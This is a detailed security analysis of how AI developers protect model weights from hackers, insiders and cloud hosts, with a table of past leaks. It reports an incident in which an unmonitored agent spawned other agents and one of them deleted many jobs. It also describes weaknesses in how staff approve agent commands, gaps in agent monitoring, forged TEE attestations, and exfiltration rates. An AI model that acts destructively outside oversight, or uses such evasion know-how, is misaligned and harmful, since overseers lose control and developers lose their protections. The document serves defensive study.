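Confidential computing extends encryption to the memory of a running machine. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts what the program inside it writes to memory. Even the server's own operating system can't read the contents. Intel's version for servers is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

The processor can also prove which program is running. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key traceable to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, a server receives the encrypted weights and sends an attestation to the key management system. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the approved program's, that system sends the decryption key in a form that only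 the protected program can open. If a technician replaced the program with one that copied the weights to a drive, the fingerprint would change and the server wouldn't get the key.

Newer systems extend this protection to the AI chips. The 2026 paper *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a system that combines Intel's TDX with Nvidia's confidential mode. According to the paper, the system protects model weights in the main processor, in the memory of the AI chips and on the links between them.

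*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's version assumes the software managing the server is hostile, so even a cloud employee with full control of that software shouldn't be able to read a customer's memory. The design also treats technicians who handle switched-off machines as potential attackers, but it assumes that the company housing a running machine won't attack the hardware. Usually the same company runs the management software, so the design protects against a cloud company's administrators but still relies on its physical security.

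Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. If the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, the key management system will still send it the key.

### Physical attacks on protected machines

In October 2025, researchers showed that they could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD servers using a device they had built from second-hand equipment for under $1,000 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The device observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. With a key from an Intel machine, the researchers could forge attestations, and they passed Nvidia's check while running programs with no protection.

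The attack exploits a weakness in how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel adopted the weaker encryption to raise that limit to 1 TB on servers. Software that handles terabytes of weights needs a lot of protected memory, so the size of the weights puts the defender at a disadvantage here, although Intel didn't make the change for AI models.

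Chuang and colleagues stole keys rather than copying a large model out of memory. Their device could observe only one memory channel, and a server has many. The attacker must also control the core of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A technician without that control couldn't carry out the attack alone, but a cloud company has both physical and administrative access to its servers. A stolen key might be enough to get the weights, because an attacker could use it to forge an attestation. If a key management system accepted the forgery, it could send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine.

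The chipmakers don't promise to stop such attacks. Intel repeats in its security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that they are out of scope, and Chuang and colleagues report the same position from AMD. Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD has added a start-up check against a related attack that makes two memory addresses point to the same data. But Sakurai, in *TEE Anchor* (2026), considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

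Sakurai proposes checking who manages a machine before trusting it with secrets. Each processor has a unique identification number, and the organisation that runs the machine issues a signed certificate for that number. A developer can then compare the number in the attestation with the one on the certificate. In tests on Intel hardware, this added about 5 milliseconds to the usual checks. It would stop a thief from passing off a server at home as one in a guarded data centre, even with a forged attestation. However, Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, so the method doesn't protect the weights from the data centre's technicians.

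### Could a cloud company take the weights?

Anthropic's use of other companies' data centres led to a public dispute in 2025. Its security policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hosted Claude, and a critic argued that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. The critic claimed that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, a competent team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers and could extract the weights without much difficulty.

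The critic thought such an order was unlikely but possible, and guessed there was about a 6 per cent chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. Someone else in the discussion put the chance near zero, because the theft would be a serious crime and the company would risk far more than it could gain. The critic replied that Volkswagen's executives had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks.

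One of Anthropic's security executives answered that the company applied its stronger protections in every deployment environment, including its partners' clouds. A second employee said that the policy didn't cover the theft the critic described, because it excluded "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic's definition rests on access to systems that process the weights. Read literally, it could include thousands of people at the cloud companies, but the critic doubted that anyone would naturally call them Anthropic's insiders.

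The second employee then said they had taken the exclusion to mean only people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and didn't believe that thousands of people at the partner companies had it. The attackers that Anthropic promised to stop included partner staff who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such staff, but didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security.

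This reading closes much of the gap in the policy, but it also commits Anthropic to the stronger claim that technicians it doesn't employ can't steal its weights. Some public evidence supports that claim for a technician acting alone. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to give its own staff no access to customers' data, and an outside security firm has reviewed the design, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. They add that outsiders generally find such restrictions hard to verify.

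The evidence is much weaker for a theft organised by the host company. Confidential computing depends on the host not attacking its own running machines, and the host could combine the physical and administrative access that an individual technician lacks. The critic seems to be right on that point, even if such a theft is improbable. A foreign government that recruited several people at the host could create the same problem on a smaller scale. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) counts both capable states and sophisticated insiders among the threats to these buildings.

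### A building with one entrance

A developer with its own data centre can design the building to keep the weights in. In a proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt sketches a data centre with thick concrete on all sides and a single entrance for people, power and data cables. The building is also a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that blocks radio signals. Staff can move freely while the developer builds and equips the site, but once training starts, nothing except people can leave.

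Guards search and scan everyone on the way out. Inside, staff work in groups of, say, five who watch each other at all times, so a thief would have to deceive or recruit the other four. Greenblatt thinks maintenance visits might be rare enough to make this affordable. He concedes that a scan could miss a storage device that contains no metal, but thinks forcing thieves to use more exotic equipment would still help.

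Greenblatt considers it "a big win" if upload limits leave attackers with only "insane physical extraction schemes". There is a good case for this view, because a hacker can attack from another country, try many times and usually avoid arrest. A physical thief needs someone inside the building, and the developer can limit how many people go in, check their backgrounds and search them. The gain is smaller if the weights are in hundreds of ordinary cloud data centres, where many more people can reach the servers.

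It is smaller still if copies exist outside data centres. Thiergart (2025), the co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said in the talk *Security* that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Thiergart expected them to do this less over time. Some laptops have room for a 2 TB model, and searches at a data centre don't protect a copy in an office. Thiergart also thought it would be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to the desert, so developers can't easily bring all the work to the data centre.

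### The SL5 Standard's physical rules

The task force's draft standard applies much of Greenblatt's approach to a network with several sites. Thiergart and colleagues base its physical rules on those for US government rooms that hold secret intelligence. All equipment with network access to the protected information, including equipment in remote offices, must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area with an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling. An engineer in San Francisco could work with the model, but only from inside a Red Zone.

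The main rules for a Red Zone are:

- Every entrance has two sets of interlocking doors, with sensors to stop one person from following another in.
- Only people with the organisation's highest clearance may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.
- Everyone else, including equipment suppliers, needs a continuous escort, and the organisation logs everything they do.
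- Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and the room's shielding blocks radio signals. Racks that process the most sensitive models have their own shielding.
- Motion sensors detect intruders. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved locked containers.

The 5-minute rule is one of the few physical measures that work better when files are large. In that time, a portable drive writing at 2,000 MB/s could copy 600 GB, which is less than a third of a 2 TB model but all of a small one. Large files don't help if the intruder takes a drive that already holds the weights, or if the thief is allowed to be there and never sets off the alarm.

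The draft also requires protection that commercial AI chips don't yet offer. The chips must resist or detect tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, and might erase that data in response. They must also control access to their own memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend for this on the main processor's TEE, which Chuang and colleagues attacked. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time. They also leave open whether a company's certification of its own building would be as meaningful as a government's.

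### Why a strict cap needs couriers

The draft confines each weight enclave to a single facility and bans direct network links between enclaves, so transfers above the cap have to go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even several encryption devices in a row could secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. They invite evidence on this, which could change the rule.

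If the rule stands, developers will need people whose job is to carry weights out of the building. A company that trains its model in one enclave, runs it in nine others and updates it every month would need 108 deliveries a year. Two sites that trained a model together and exchanged updates by courier every day would need 730. Greenblatt's design needs fewer trips, but it may also involve someone carrying the finished weights from a training site to the data centre that serves customers.

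These deliveries complicate the search at the exit. Guards can stop anyone carrying a drive if no storage may leave, but once some drives are allowed out, the guards have to check that each one is approved, that its contents are encrypted and that it reaches its destination. The draft requires "appropriate physical safeguards" for the media and leaves the developer to decide what those should be.

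Encryption limits what a dishonest courier can gain. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves could keep encrypted weights until someone leaks the key or breaks the cipher. Breaking a modern cipher would probably take so long that the model would be obsolete by then, but a key could leak soon after the theft. A courier who carries terabytes of encrypted weights is therefore less of a threat to a developer than an employee who can use the 32-byte key.

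## What can a privileged insider do that an outsider cannot?

A cap on outgoing data applies to insiders and remote hackers alike. At 43 GB a day, either would need 47 days to send out 2 TB of weights. A privileged insider does better than a hacker only by getting the cap raised, using a route that avoids it, or going unnoticed for longer.

Some insiders may be able to approve large transfers or influence the cap and its exceptions. Others know which activity the monitoring treats as normal, or work on systems where weights legitimately move in bulk. These privileges are more useful to a thief when the weights are large, provided that one person can use them alone. Under a cap of 43 GB a day, a 100 MB adapter takes about three minutes to transfer, so a thief doesn't need an exception. Transferring 2 TB of weights would take 47 days under the same cap, but an exception that allowed 10 Gbit/s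 would cut that to about half an hour.

### Approving a large transfer

Every developer needs someone who can send weights to a new data centre or a cloud partner. If one employee can order such a transfer and choose the destination, the size of the weights hardly matters, because the company's own systems do the copying at full speed.

The usual counter is two-party authorisation, which requires a second employee to approve a sensitive action. Anthropic applies it to requests for access to model weights. To illustrate how much it can help, suppose 100 employees can request a transfer, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights. The chance that at least one of them is willing is 9.5 per cent, while the chance that at least two are willing is 0.46 per cent, about a twentieth as high.

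But a thief doesn't need an accomplice if the second employee approves a false request by mistake. If that happened half the time, the risk in the example would go back up to 5 per cent. Anthropic found a similar weakness in how employees review commands from its coding agent, which often has to ask before running one. Even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant could probably get past this check. Anthropic thinks employees likely grow careless because nearly all the commands are harmless. Requests to move weights are rarer and more serious, so approvers may examine them more closely.

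Approving each copy becomes difficult at a developer that sends several full copies between sites every day. Staff there would instead have to approve the program that makes the copies and its list of destinations. Anyone who can change the program could then steal the weights, so changes to it also need a second approver.

Approval also creates a record of who asked for a transfer and who agreed to it. That record deters an engineer who lives near the office more than a hacker in a country that won't extradite them, but it is less of a deterrent to an insider who plans to leave the country before being caught.

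### Changing the cap

A developer that caps outgoing data will sometimes need to exceed the cap, for instance when it opens a data centre or releases a model. If software sets the cap, somebody has an account that can raise it, and a thief with that account can steal the weights in minutes instead of weeks.

One counter is to let only the network team raise the cap and only the researchers read the weights, so that a thief needs help from both groups. Companies find this separation hard to maintain because a few senior administrators often have broad rights so that they can make emergency repairs, and those administrators then become the main insider risk.

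The other defense is to set the limit in hardware, as the SL5 task force's draft requires for its weight enclaves. An administrator can't raise a hardware limit through software, and changing the equipment requires entering a guarded room with a second person present. This removes most of the insider's advantage in getting around the limit, but the developer can't exceed it either, which is why the draft has to include couriers.

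### Knowing what looks normal

An engineer who schedules transfers knows how large they usually are and which ones people question, whereas a hacker has to find this out while already at risk of detection.

Some privileged staff also know where the monitoring has gaps. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, describes an incident on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use wasn't being logged by Anthropic gave an agent an open-ended task there. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check, and its later monitoring still doesn't cover all employees and all use of its sensitive machines.

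Nobody stole weights in that incident, and the monitoring covers AI agents rather than network transfers. But the incident shows that a company can exempt someone from monitoring while giving them access to sensitive systems. In a separate test, a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of agents and found several new ones. Anthropic has fixed some of them, but a dishonest employee could have much longer to look.

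A developer can make this knowledge less useful by relying on fixed rules. Anthropic, for example, blocks its cloud systems from writing weights to storage outside its own security perimeter. Such a rule applies even when a transfer's size and timing look normal, so knowing the normal pattern doesn't help a thief get past it. The thief has to get the rule changed, which again requires a second person.

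### Working where weights move in bulk

An engineer may have access to internal links that can carry a whole model in seconds. But stealing the weights means moving them somewhere the developer doesn't control, so a fast internal link helps only if it leads to a place with weaker protection, such as a partner's cloud or a laptop.

Anthropic allows only company-managed devices that it has explicitly approved to log in to systems containing weights, and it rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations. These rules are very useful against a hacker who tries to use a stolen password from their own computer, but an employee using an approved laptop in the office passes both checks.

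Separating the ability to move the weights from the ability to read them helps more against that employee. An engineer can start a transfer of encrypted weights without having the key. The greatest risk comes from people who can both read the weights and choose where to send them, and a developer can keep that group much smaller than the group whose work involves weights.

### Which insiders Anthropic plans for

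Anthropic's February 2026 report gives the clearest public account of which thieves a developer expects to stop. Its stronger protections, ASL-3, cover cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. The report excludes three groups:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, whether through new hacking techniques or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, which could develop new attacks using flaws unknown to the software's makers
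- sophisticated insiders, meaning those with access to systems that process weights

The last exclusion is odd given Anthropic's own controls. Two-party approval is meant to check people who request access to the weights, and Anthropic defines anyone who can make such a request as a sophisticated insider. So Anthropic has a control aimed at these people but doesn't promise that it will stop them. It promises to stop only insiders whose jobs give them no way to access the weights, such as recruiters or accountants.

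The August report keeps the same limits, according to the blogger's summary. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new hacking techniques. It also expects stealing weights to become more tempting, because developers are making it harder to misuse a model through ordinary accounts or to copy its abilities from its answers. That applies to hackers as much as to employees.

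Anthropic's stated reason for the exclusion is that stopping the excluded attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". That reason is about the investment required and applies to state hackers as well as employees, so the exclusion doesn't show that the size of the weights makes insiders more likely to steal them. A developer with 10 GB of weights would have just as much trouble defending them from the people who work with them, and more trouble defending them from everyone else.

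### When a hacker has an insider's credentials

In a hybrid theft, an outside hacker uses an insider's credentials. The insider may have sold them, given them up under threat, or not noticed that they were stolen. A hacker who logs in as an administrator has some of the powers described above, so a developer can't defend against insiders and hackers separately. Anthropic also links the two in its first exclusion, which lists "insider compromise" among the methods of a state programme.

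Stolen credentials don't give a hacker everything the real employee has, however.

| Advantage | Privileged insider | Hacker with an administrator's credentials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requesting a large transfer | Can answer a colleague's questions about it | Can make the request, but the real employee may notice |
| Raising the cap | Possible if the job includes running it and software sets it | Possible if the account can change it and software sets it |
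| Knowing what looks normal | Learns this at work | Has to spend time inside the network to learn it |
| Using approved devices and locations | Already has them | Has to take over an approved device as well |
| Staying logged in | Can log in again whenever necessary | May lose access when the session ends |

Size helps the defender most in the last row. Anthropic makes its privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, with a physical security key that a fake login page can't imitate. Suppose a hacker takes over one session and the transfer stops when it ends. At 10 Gbit/s, up to 4.5 TB could leave in that hour, more than enough for a 2 TB model. With a cap of 1 TB a day, only about 42 GB could leave, or 2 per cent of the weights. A hacker or an employee could still take a small file in one hour, but to take the whole model the hacker would need 48 such sessions, while the employee could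 keep logging in.

A well-known fictional theft follows this hybrid pattern. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four other forecasters published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. In the scenario, Chinese agents use an insider's administrator credentials to steal the weights of an American company's best model, which total about 2.5 TB. The insider might be willing, coerced or unaware. The thieves take about 100 GB from each of 25 servers and finish in under two hours. An AI system that monitors traffic detects an unusual transfer only after the weights have been stolen.

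To move 2.5 TB in two hours, thieves using 25 servers would need to average 2.8 Gbit/s in total, or about 110 Mbit/s per server. Splitting the transfer keeps each server's traffic modest, but a site-wide cap would apply to the combined traffic. The theft would take two and a half days under a cap of 1 TB a day, or 58 days under a cap of 43 GB a day, unless the thieves could also use the administrator's credentials to raise the cap.

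The story in AI 2027 therefore depends on the fictional company having a loose site-wide cap or none. It illustrates how an insider's credentials could give access to the servers and a loose or missing cap could let the weights out quickly. Because it is fiction written by forecasters, it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen weights this way or could do so now.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

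Developers have valuable secrets besides their weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examines how developers could protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who learned of this technique before its publication wouldn't have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

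Some of these insights have no natural "size defense", according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, because a thief could pick one up from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the main idea behind the transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak in a chat at a party.

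The table compares how long it takes to send several kinds of secret over a 10 Mbit/s link, assuming 6 bytes per word of text and 40 bytes per line of code.

| Secret | Approximate size | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-hour conversation, as text | 54 kB | 0.04 seconds |
| Training software of 50,000 lines | 2 MB | 1.6 seconds |
| 2,000 pages of documents, as plain text | 6 MB | 5 seconds |
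| One-hour conversation, as compressed audio | 14 MB | 12 seconds |
| Weights of a frontier model | 2 TB | 18.5 days |

Any cap loose enough for a company to do business would let through everything in the first four rows. Developers therefore have to limit who knows what. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing insights into compartments, so that at the higher levels of security no single employee has access to a complete set. This is harder than protecting weights because researchers need to discuss their work and combine ideas from different projects, whereas a developer can keep weights on servers and off laptops.

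The 20 specialists who contributed to the RAND study overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human spying are among the main risks to algorithmic insights. They worry about people because insights are small, widely shared and easy to remember. Their judgement doesn't rank the threats to weights, and if anything it suggests that those threats might rank differently.

In a California criminal case involving secrets of this kind, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with using a device to intercept spoken conversations. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that OpenAI found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room, traced it to the engineer, and then fired the engineer. OpenAI says it had evidence that the engineer planned to place more recorders around the building, but has no sign that the engineer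 improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. These are allegations, and the complaint doesn't give a purpose for the recordings.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that security researchers said the case showed a need for tighter control of employees' access to sensitive information. To protect against hidden microphones, that would have to include control over who can enter a meeting room.

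Even a thief who wants to use a model may find a small secret more convenient to steal than the weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a short code that lets software send requests to a model. According to the blogger's summary, the key gave them access for about two weeks to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. They didn't get any weights. Anthropic shut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, whereas someone with the weights could have kept using the model indefinitely.

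### What the Google and xAI engineers took

If the size of the weights deters insiders, employees should steal mostly code and documents. The best-documented case at an AI developer fits this. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* does not list model weights among the contents of those pages. It lists the design of Google's AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a specialised network card.

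In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

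A disorganised thief can steal documents much more easily than weights. The judge in Ding's case found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet the uploads continued for about eleven months, and Ding still worked at Google eight months after they ended. The 2,000 pages come to about 6 MB as plain text. Even if each page were a 1 MB image, they would total 2 GB, which would take 27 minutes to upload at 10 Mbit/s. To take 2 TB of weights over the same eleven months, Ding would have had to upload 6 GB every day, a thousand times the size of all 2,000 pages as plain text.

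In the second case, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in August 2025. The company accused Li of copying confidential files from a work laptop to personal storage before leaving for a job at OpenAI. News reports of the lawsuit described trade secrets connected with xAI's Grok models, but not a complete copy of their weights. A complaint is only an allegation, so this case is weaker evidence than Ding's conviction.

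Size is only one possible reason for these choices. Ding wanted to build an AI supercomputer in China and told potential investors that this was possible by copying and modifying Google's technology. The designs of Google's chips and software were more useful for that than a finished model. An engineer who moves to a rival with strong models of its own also has little use for the old employer's weights, and the new employer couldn't sell them openly. Know-how also stays useful longer, because it can improve several generations of models, while a stolen model falls behind within a year or two.

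Access probably matters too. Most engineers work with documents and code every day and can take them, but developers often restrict the weights to far fewer people. Ding's case gives a further reason to doubt that size was decisive, because the trade secrets in the case didn't include the weights of Google's small models either, and those would have fitted on a memory card.

Two engineers are a very small sample, and it includes only people who were caught or accused. An insider who quietly helped a government take weights would probably not appear in court records. The two cases are consistent with the idea that the size of the weights leads insiders to take code and know-how instead, but the engineers' aims and access would explain their choices just as well.

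## What do past thefts of weights and other very large data sets show?

Ding took files that would fit on any memory card, but other thieves have taken terabytes from companies and intelligence agencies, and several sets of AI weights have leaked. The table lists the best-documented cases. "Claimed" marks a volume reported only by the thieves, who often exaggerate to get a ransom. "None known" means that public accounts don't mention an egress cap, though the victim may have had one.

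| Case | Volume | Route | Duration | When the victim noticed | Egress cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NovelAI, 2022 | About 50 GB, including weights | Hackers, through code repositories | Not disclosed | Within about a day | None known |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | About 220 GB | Leak by someone who had the files | A week after release to researchers | When the download link appeared | Irrelevant: Meta had sent the files out |
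| Mistral's "Miqu", 2024 | 25 to 49 GB per file | Leak by a customer's employee | Not disclosed | Within days of the upload | Irrelevant: the customer had a copy |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Not disclosed | Misused internal credentials, then a cloud provider | Not disclosed | 6 and 24 October; confirmed effect on weights by 9 November | None known |
| Company in Mandiant's 2013 report | 6.5 TB, compressed | Hackers | 10 months | Not disclosed | None known |
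| Sony Pictures, 2014 | 100 TB (claimed) | Hackers | About two months | When the hackers disabled its computers | None known |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | 6 TB (claimed) | Hackers with stolen credentials | Up to 4 days | The day after the copying ended, when the hackers encrypted its systems | None known |
| Disney, 2024 | 1.1 TB | Hacker with an employee's credentials | Around May 2024 | July 2024 | None known |
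| Conduent, 2024–25 | 8.5 TB (claimed) | Hackers | Up to 84 days | At the end, when its operations were disrupted | None known |
| CIA, "Vault 7", 2016 | 180 GB to 34 TB | Employee with administrator access | Spring 2016 | March 2017 | Irrelevant: isolated network |
| NSA, Harold Martin | About 50 TB | Contractor took it home | About 20 years | August 2016 | Irrelevant: carried out |

### Leaks by people who already had the files

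Meta released LLaMA, a family of four large language models, in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. A week later, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download all four. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one, since Meta reported no break-in and said only that some people had tried to get around its approval process. A cap on data leaving Meta's network couldn't have prevented the leak, because Meta was deliberately giving the weights to approved researchers.

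The size of the files also did little to slow their spread. At 1 Gbit/s, 220 GB takes about half an hour to download. The leaker used BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file pass pieces of it to each other, so one person with an ordinary connection could supply thousands.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed within days that it was an old Mistral model and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would have taken about 140 GB. The uploaded files used between 3 and 6 bits, so the smallest was less than a fifth of that size.

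Mensch said the leaked copy contained a watermark, so Miqu is a rare real-world example of the defence that Brown and colleagues tested. The watermark didn't deter the employee, and Mensch didn't say whether it had helped Mistral identify the customer.

Both leakers had readable files outside the developer's control and didn't need to get past its encryption or monitoring. Their success is weak evidence about whether an engineer could steal weights from an employer's guarded servers. It is more relevant to a developer that lets other companies hold its weights.

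### Weights that hackers reached

NovelAI sells AI-generated stories and pictures. In October 2022, days after it launched a new image model, hackers broke into its account on GitHub, a site for storing code, and into other repositories. About 50 GB of its software and models then appeared online. GitHub (2022) logged a takedown notice from NovelAI on 30 November, almost eight weeks after the breach, but copies of the model had already spread widely.

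NovelAI's image model took up about 4 GB in its compact form, which a 10 Mbit/s link can send in under an hour. Under a transfer cap of 43 GB a day, the whole 50 GB would have taken 28 hours, compared with 47 days for a 2 TB model. The theft shows that hackers will take weights when they can reach them, but these weights were too small for a cap to offer much protection.

The clearest confirmed case since then is the breach of Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first notice, the company said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company reported on 9 November, more than a month after finding the misuse, that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights"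 for a limited set of accounts.

"Incomplete" could mean that the models were still in training or that the intruder reached only some of the files. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, translates it as "unfinished". Since Fireworks specialises in open models, the weights were probably customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. They may have been no larger than the adapters discussed earlier, but Fireworks has not published how much data was taken.

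A second break-in followed on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. It involved tens of thousands of files, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, according to 杨. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the first break-in, while 杨 lists the weights among the combined losses from both.

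An intruder can keep access to data after a breach is detected, as happened at Uber, a customer of Fireworks. Fireworks started containment on 6 October, but someone used Fireworks' credentials to read Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber didn't cut the connection until 9 October. Uber's alerts never went off because the credentials were valid. Two days is a long time if outgoing data isn't capped, since copying 2 TB at 1 Gbit/s takes only 4.4 hours. David cautions that no public statement confirms that the same intruder was behind all the related incidents.

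### Why hackers may leave the weights behind

Fireworks linked its breach to LLMjacking, in which criminals break into a company's AI accounts and sell other people access to the models at the company's expense. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's investigators had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. A criminal who resells access doesn't have to copy weights or rent servers to run them, so many thieves would probably prefer to steal account credentials even if the weights were small.

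*Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* (Davies, 2026) describes a group that also gained access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but not to its weights. The targets of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face included internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company analysed the attack with an open-weight model on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it within the company's systems.

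As of early December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a complete set of weights. But hackers have reached other secrets at these companies. In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology and took details about the technology's design, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

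Three researchers from Hacktron got further in July 2026 while taking part in OpenAI's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron as a small firm in India. With Claude's help, the researchers went from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum to its main code repository in less than 72 hours. *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (吕, 2026) reports that they could read some of the files and submitted one code change to prove their access, then stopped. OpenAI paid them $6,500.

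People familiar with OpenAI's systems said that the repository contains no model weights. Storing the weights separately protected them, so their size made no difference. Nobody knows whether the researchers could have used the code to reach the weights, or how much they could have copied before OpenAI noticed.

Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reports that the music company Suno told the news site 404 Media that a breach it discovered in November 2025 also primarily involved source code, which was outdated. Ding's and Li's alleged or proven thefts fit the same pattern of mainly code being taken, but that pattern could also arise because code was easier to reach.

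### Terabytes that left over a network

Outside AI, hackers have taken data sets larger than most frontier models. In 2013, the security company Mandiant reported that APT1, a hacking group it linked to the Chinese military, had taken 6.5 TB of compressed data from one organisation over ten months.

The theft averaged about 21 GB a day, or 2 Mbit/s, a rate at which 2 TB would take about three months. The thieves could have kept up that average under a cap of 43 GB a day, so the cap would have had little effect unless someone noticed them. APT1 kept its access to a victim for almost a year on average. A patient state group may therefore accept the delay from a moderate cap, in which case the developer would have to detect the theft to stop it.

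Other thieves moved much faster. In February 2024, hackers broke into Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical bills in the United States, by using stolen credentials on a remote-access portal that didn't require a second form of identification. They copied data between 17 and 20 February and encrypted the company's systems on 21 February. The company couldn't confirm until 7 March that the hackers had taken a substantial quantity of data.

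The hackers claimed to have taken 6 TB. If that is true, they averaged about 140 Mbit/s over the four days, and at that rate could have copied 2 TB in 32 hours. With a cap of 43 GB a day, the same theft would have taken 140 days, but a company that exchanges records with hospitals and insurers all day might not have been able to operate under that cap.

Conduent, which handles payments and paperwork for governments and large companies, had intruders in its network from 21 October 2024 to 13 January 2025. A criminal group claimed to have stolen 8.5 TB, which would average about 100 GB a day over that period. Conduent has confirmed the intrusion and the theft of files, but the 8.5 TB figure comes from the group.

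The size of the Disney theft is better documented. According to the US Justice Department, a hacker who later pleaded guilty downloaded about 1.1 TB from thousands of Disney's channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. The hacker had published a supposed AI art program containing malicious code, which gave the hacker a Disney employee's passwords when the employee installed it. Because Disney's messages were on Slack's servers, a cap on data leaving Disney's own network wouldn't have limited the download. A developer has the same problem when it keeps copies of its weights in other companies' clouds.

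The hackers who attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 claimed to have taken 100 TB, the largest and least believable volume in the table. They published only a small fraction of that amount. The FBI, which blamed North Korea, confirmed that they had stolen large quantities of data but didn't endorse the figure. Investigators told the New York Times that the hackers had spent more than two months exploring the network. To take 100 TB in two months, they would have had to average more than 150 Mbit/s.

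None of these companies has said that the volume of outgoing data revealed the theft. At Sony, Change Healthcare and Conduent, the attack became obvious when computers stopped working, and Disney learned of its loss when the hacker contacted the company and published the messages. Someone who wanted to run a stolen model in private would have no reason to disable computers, contact the company or publish what they took.

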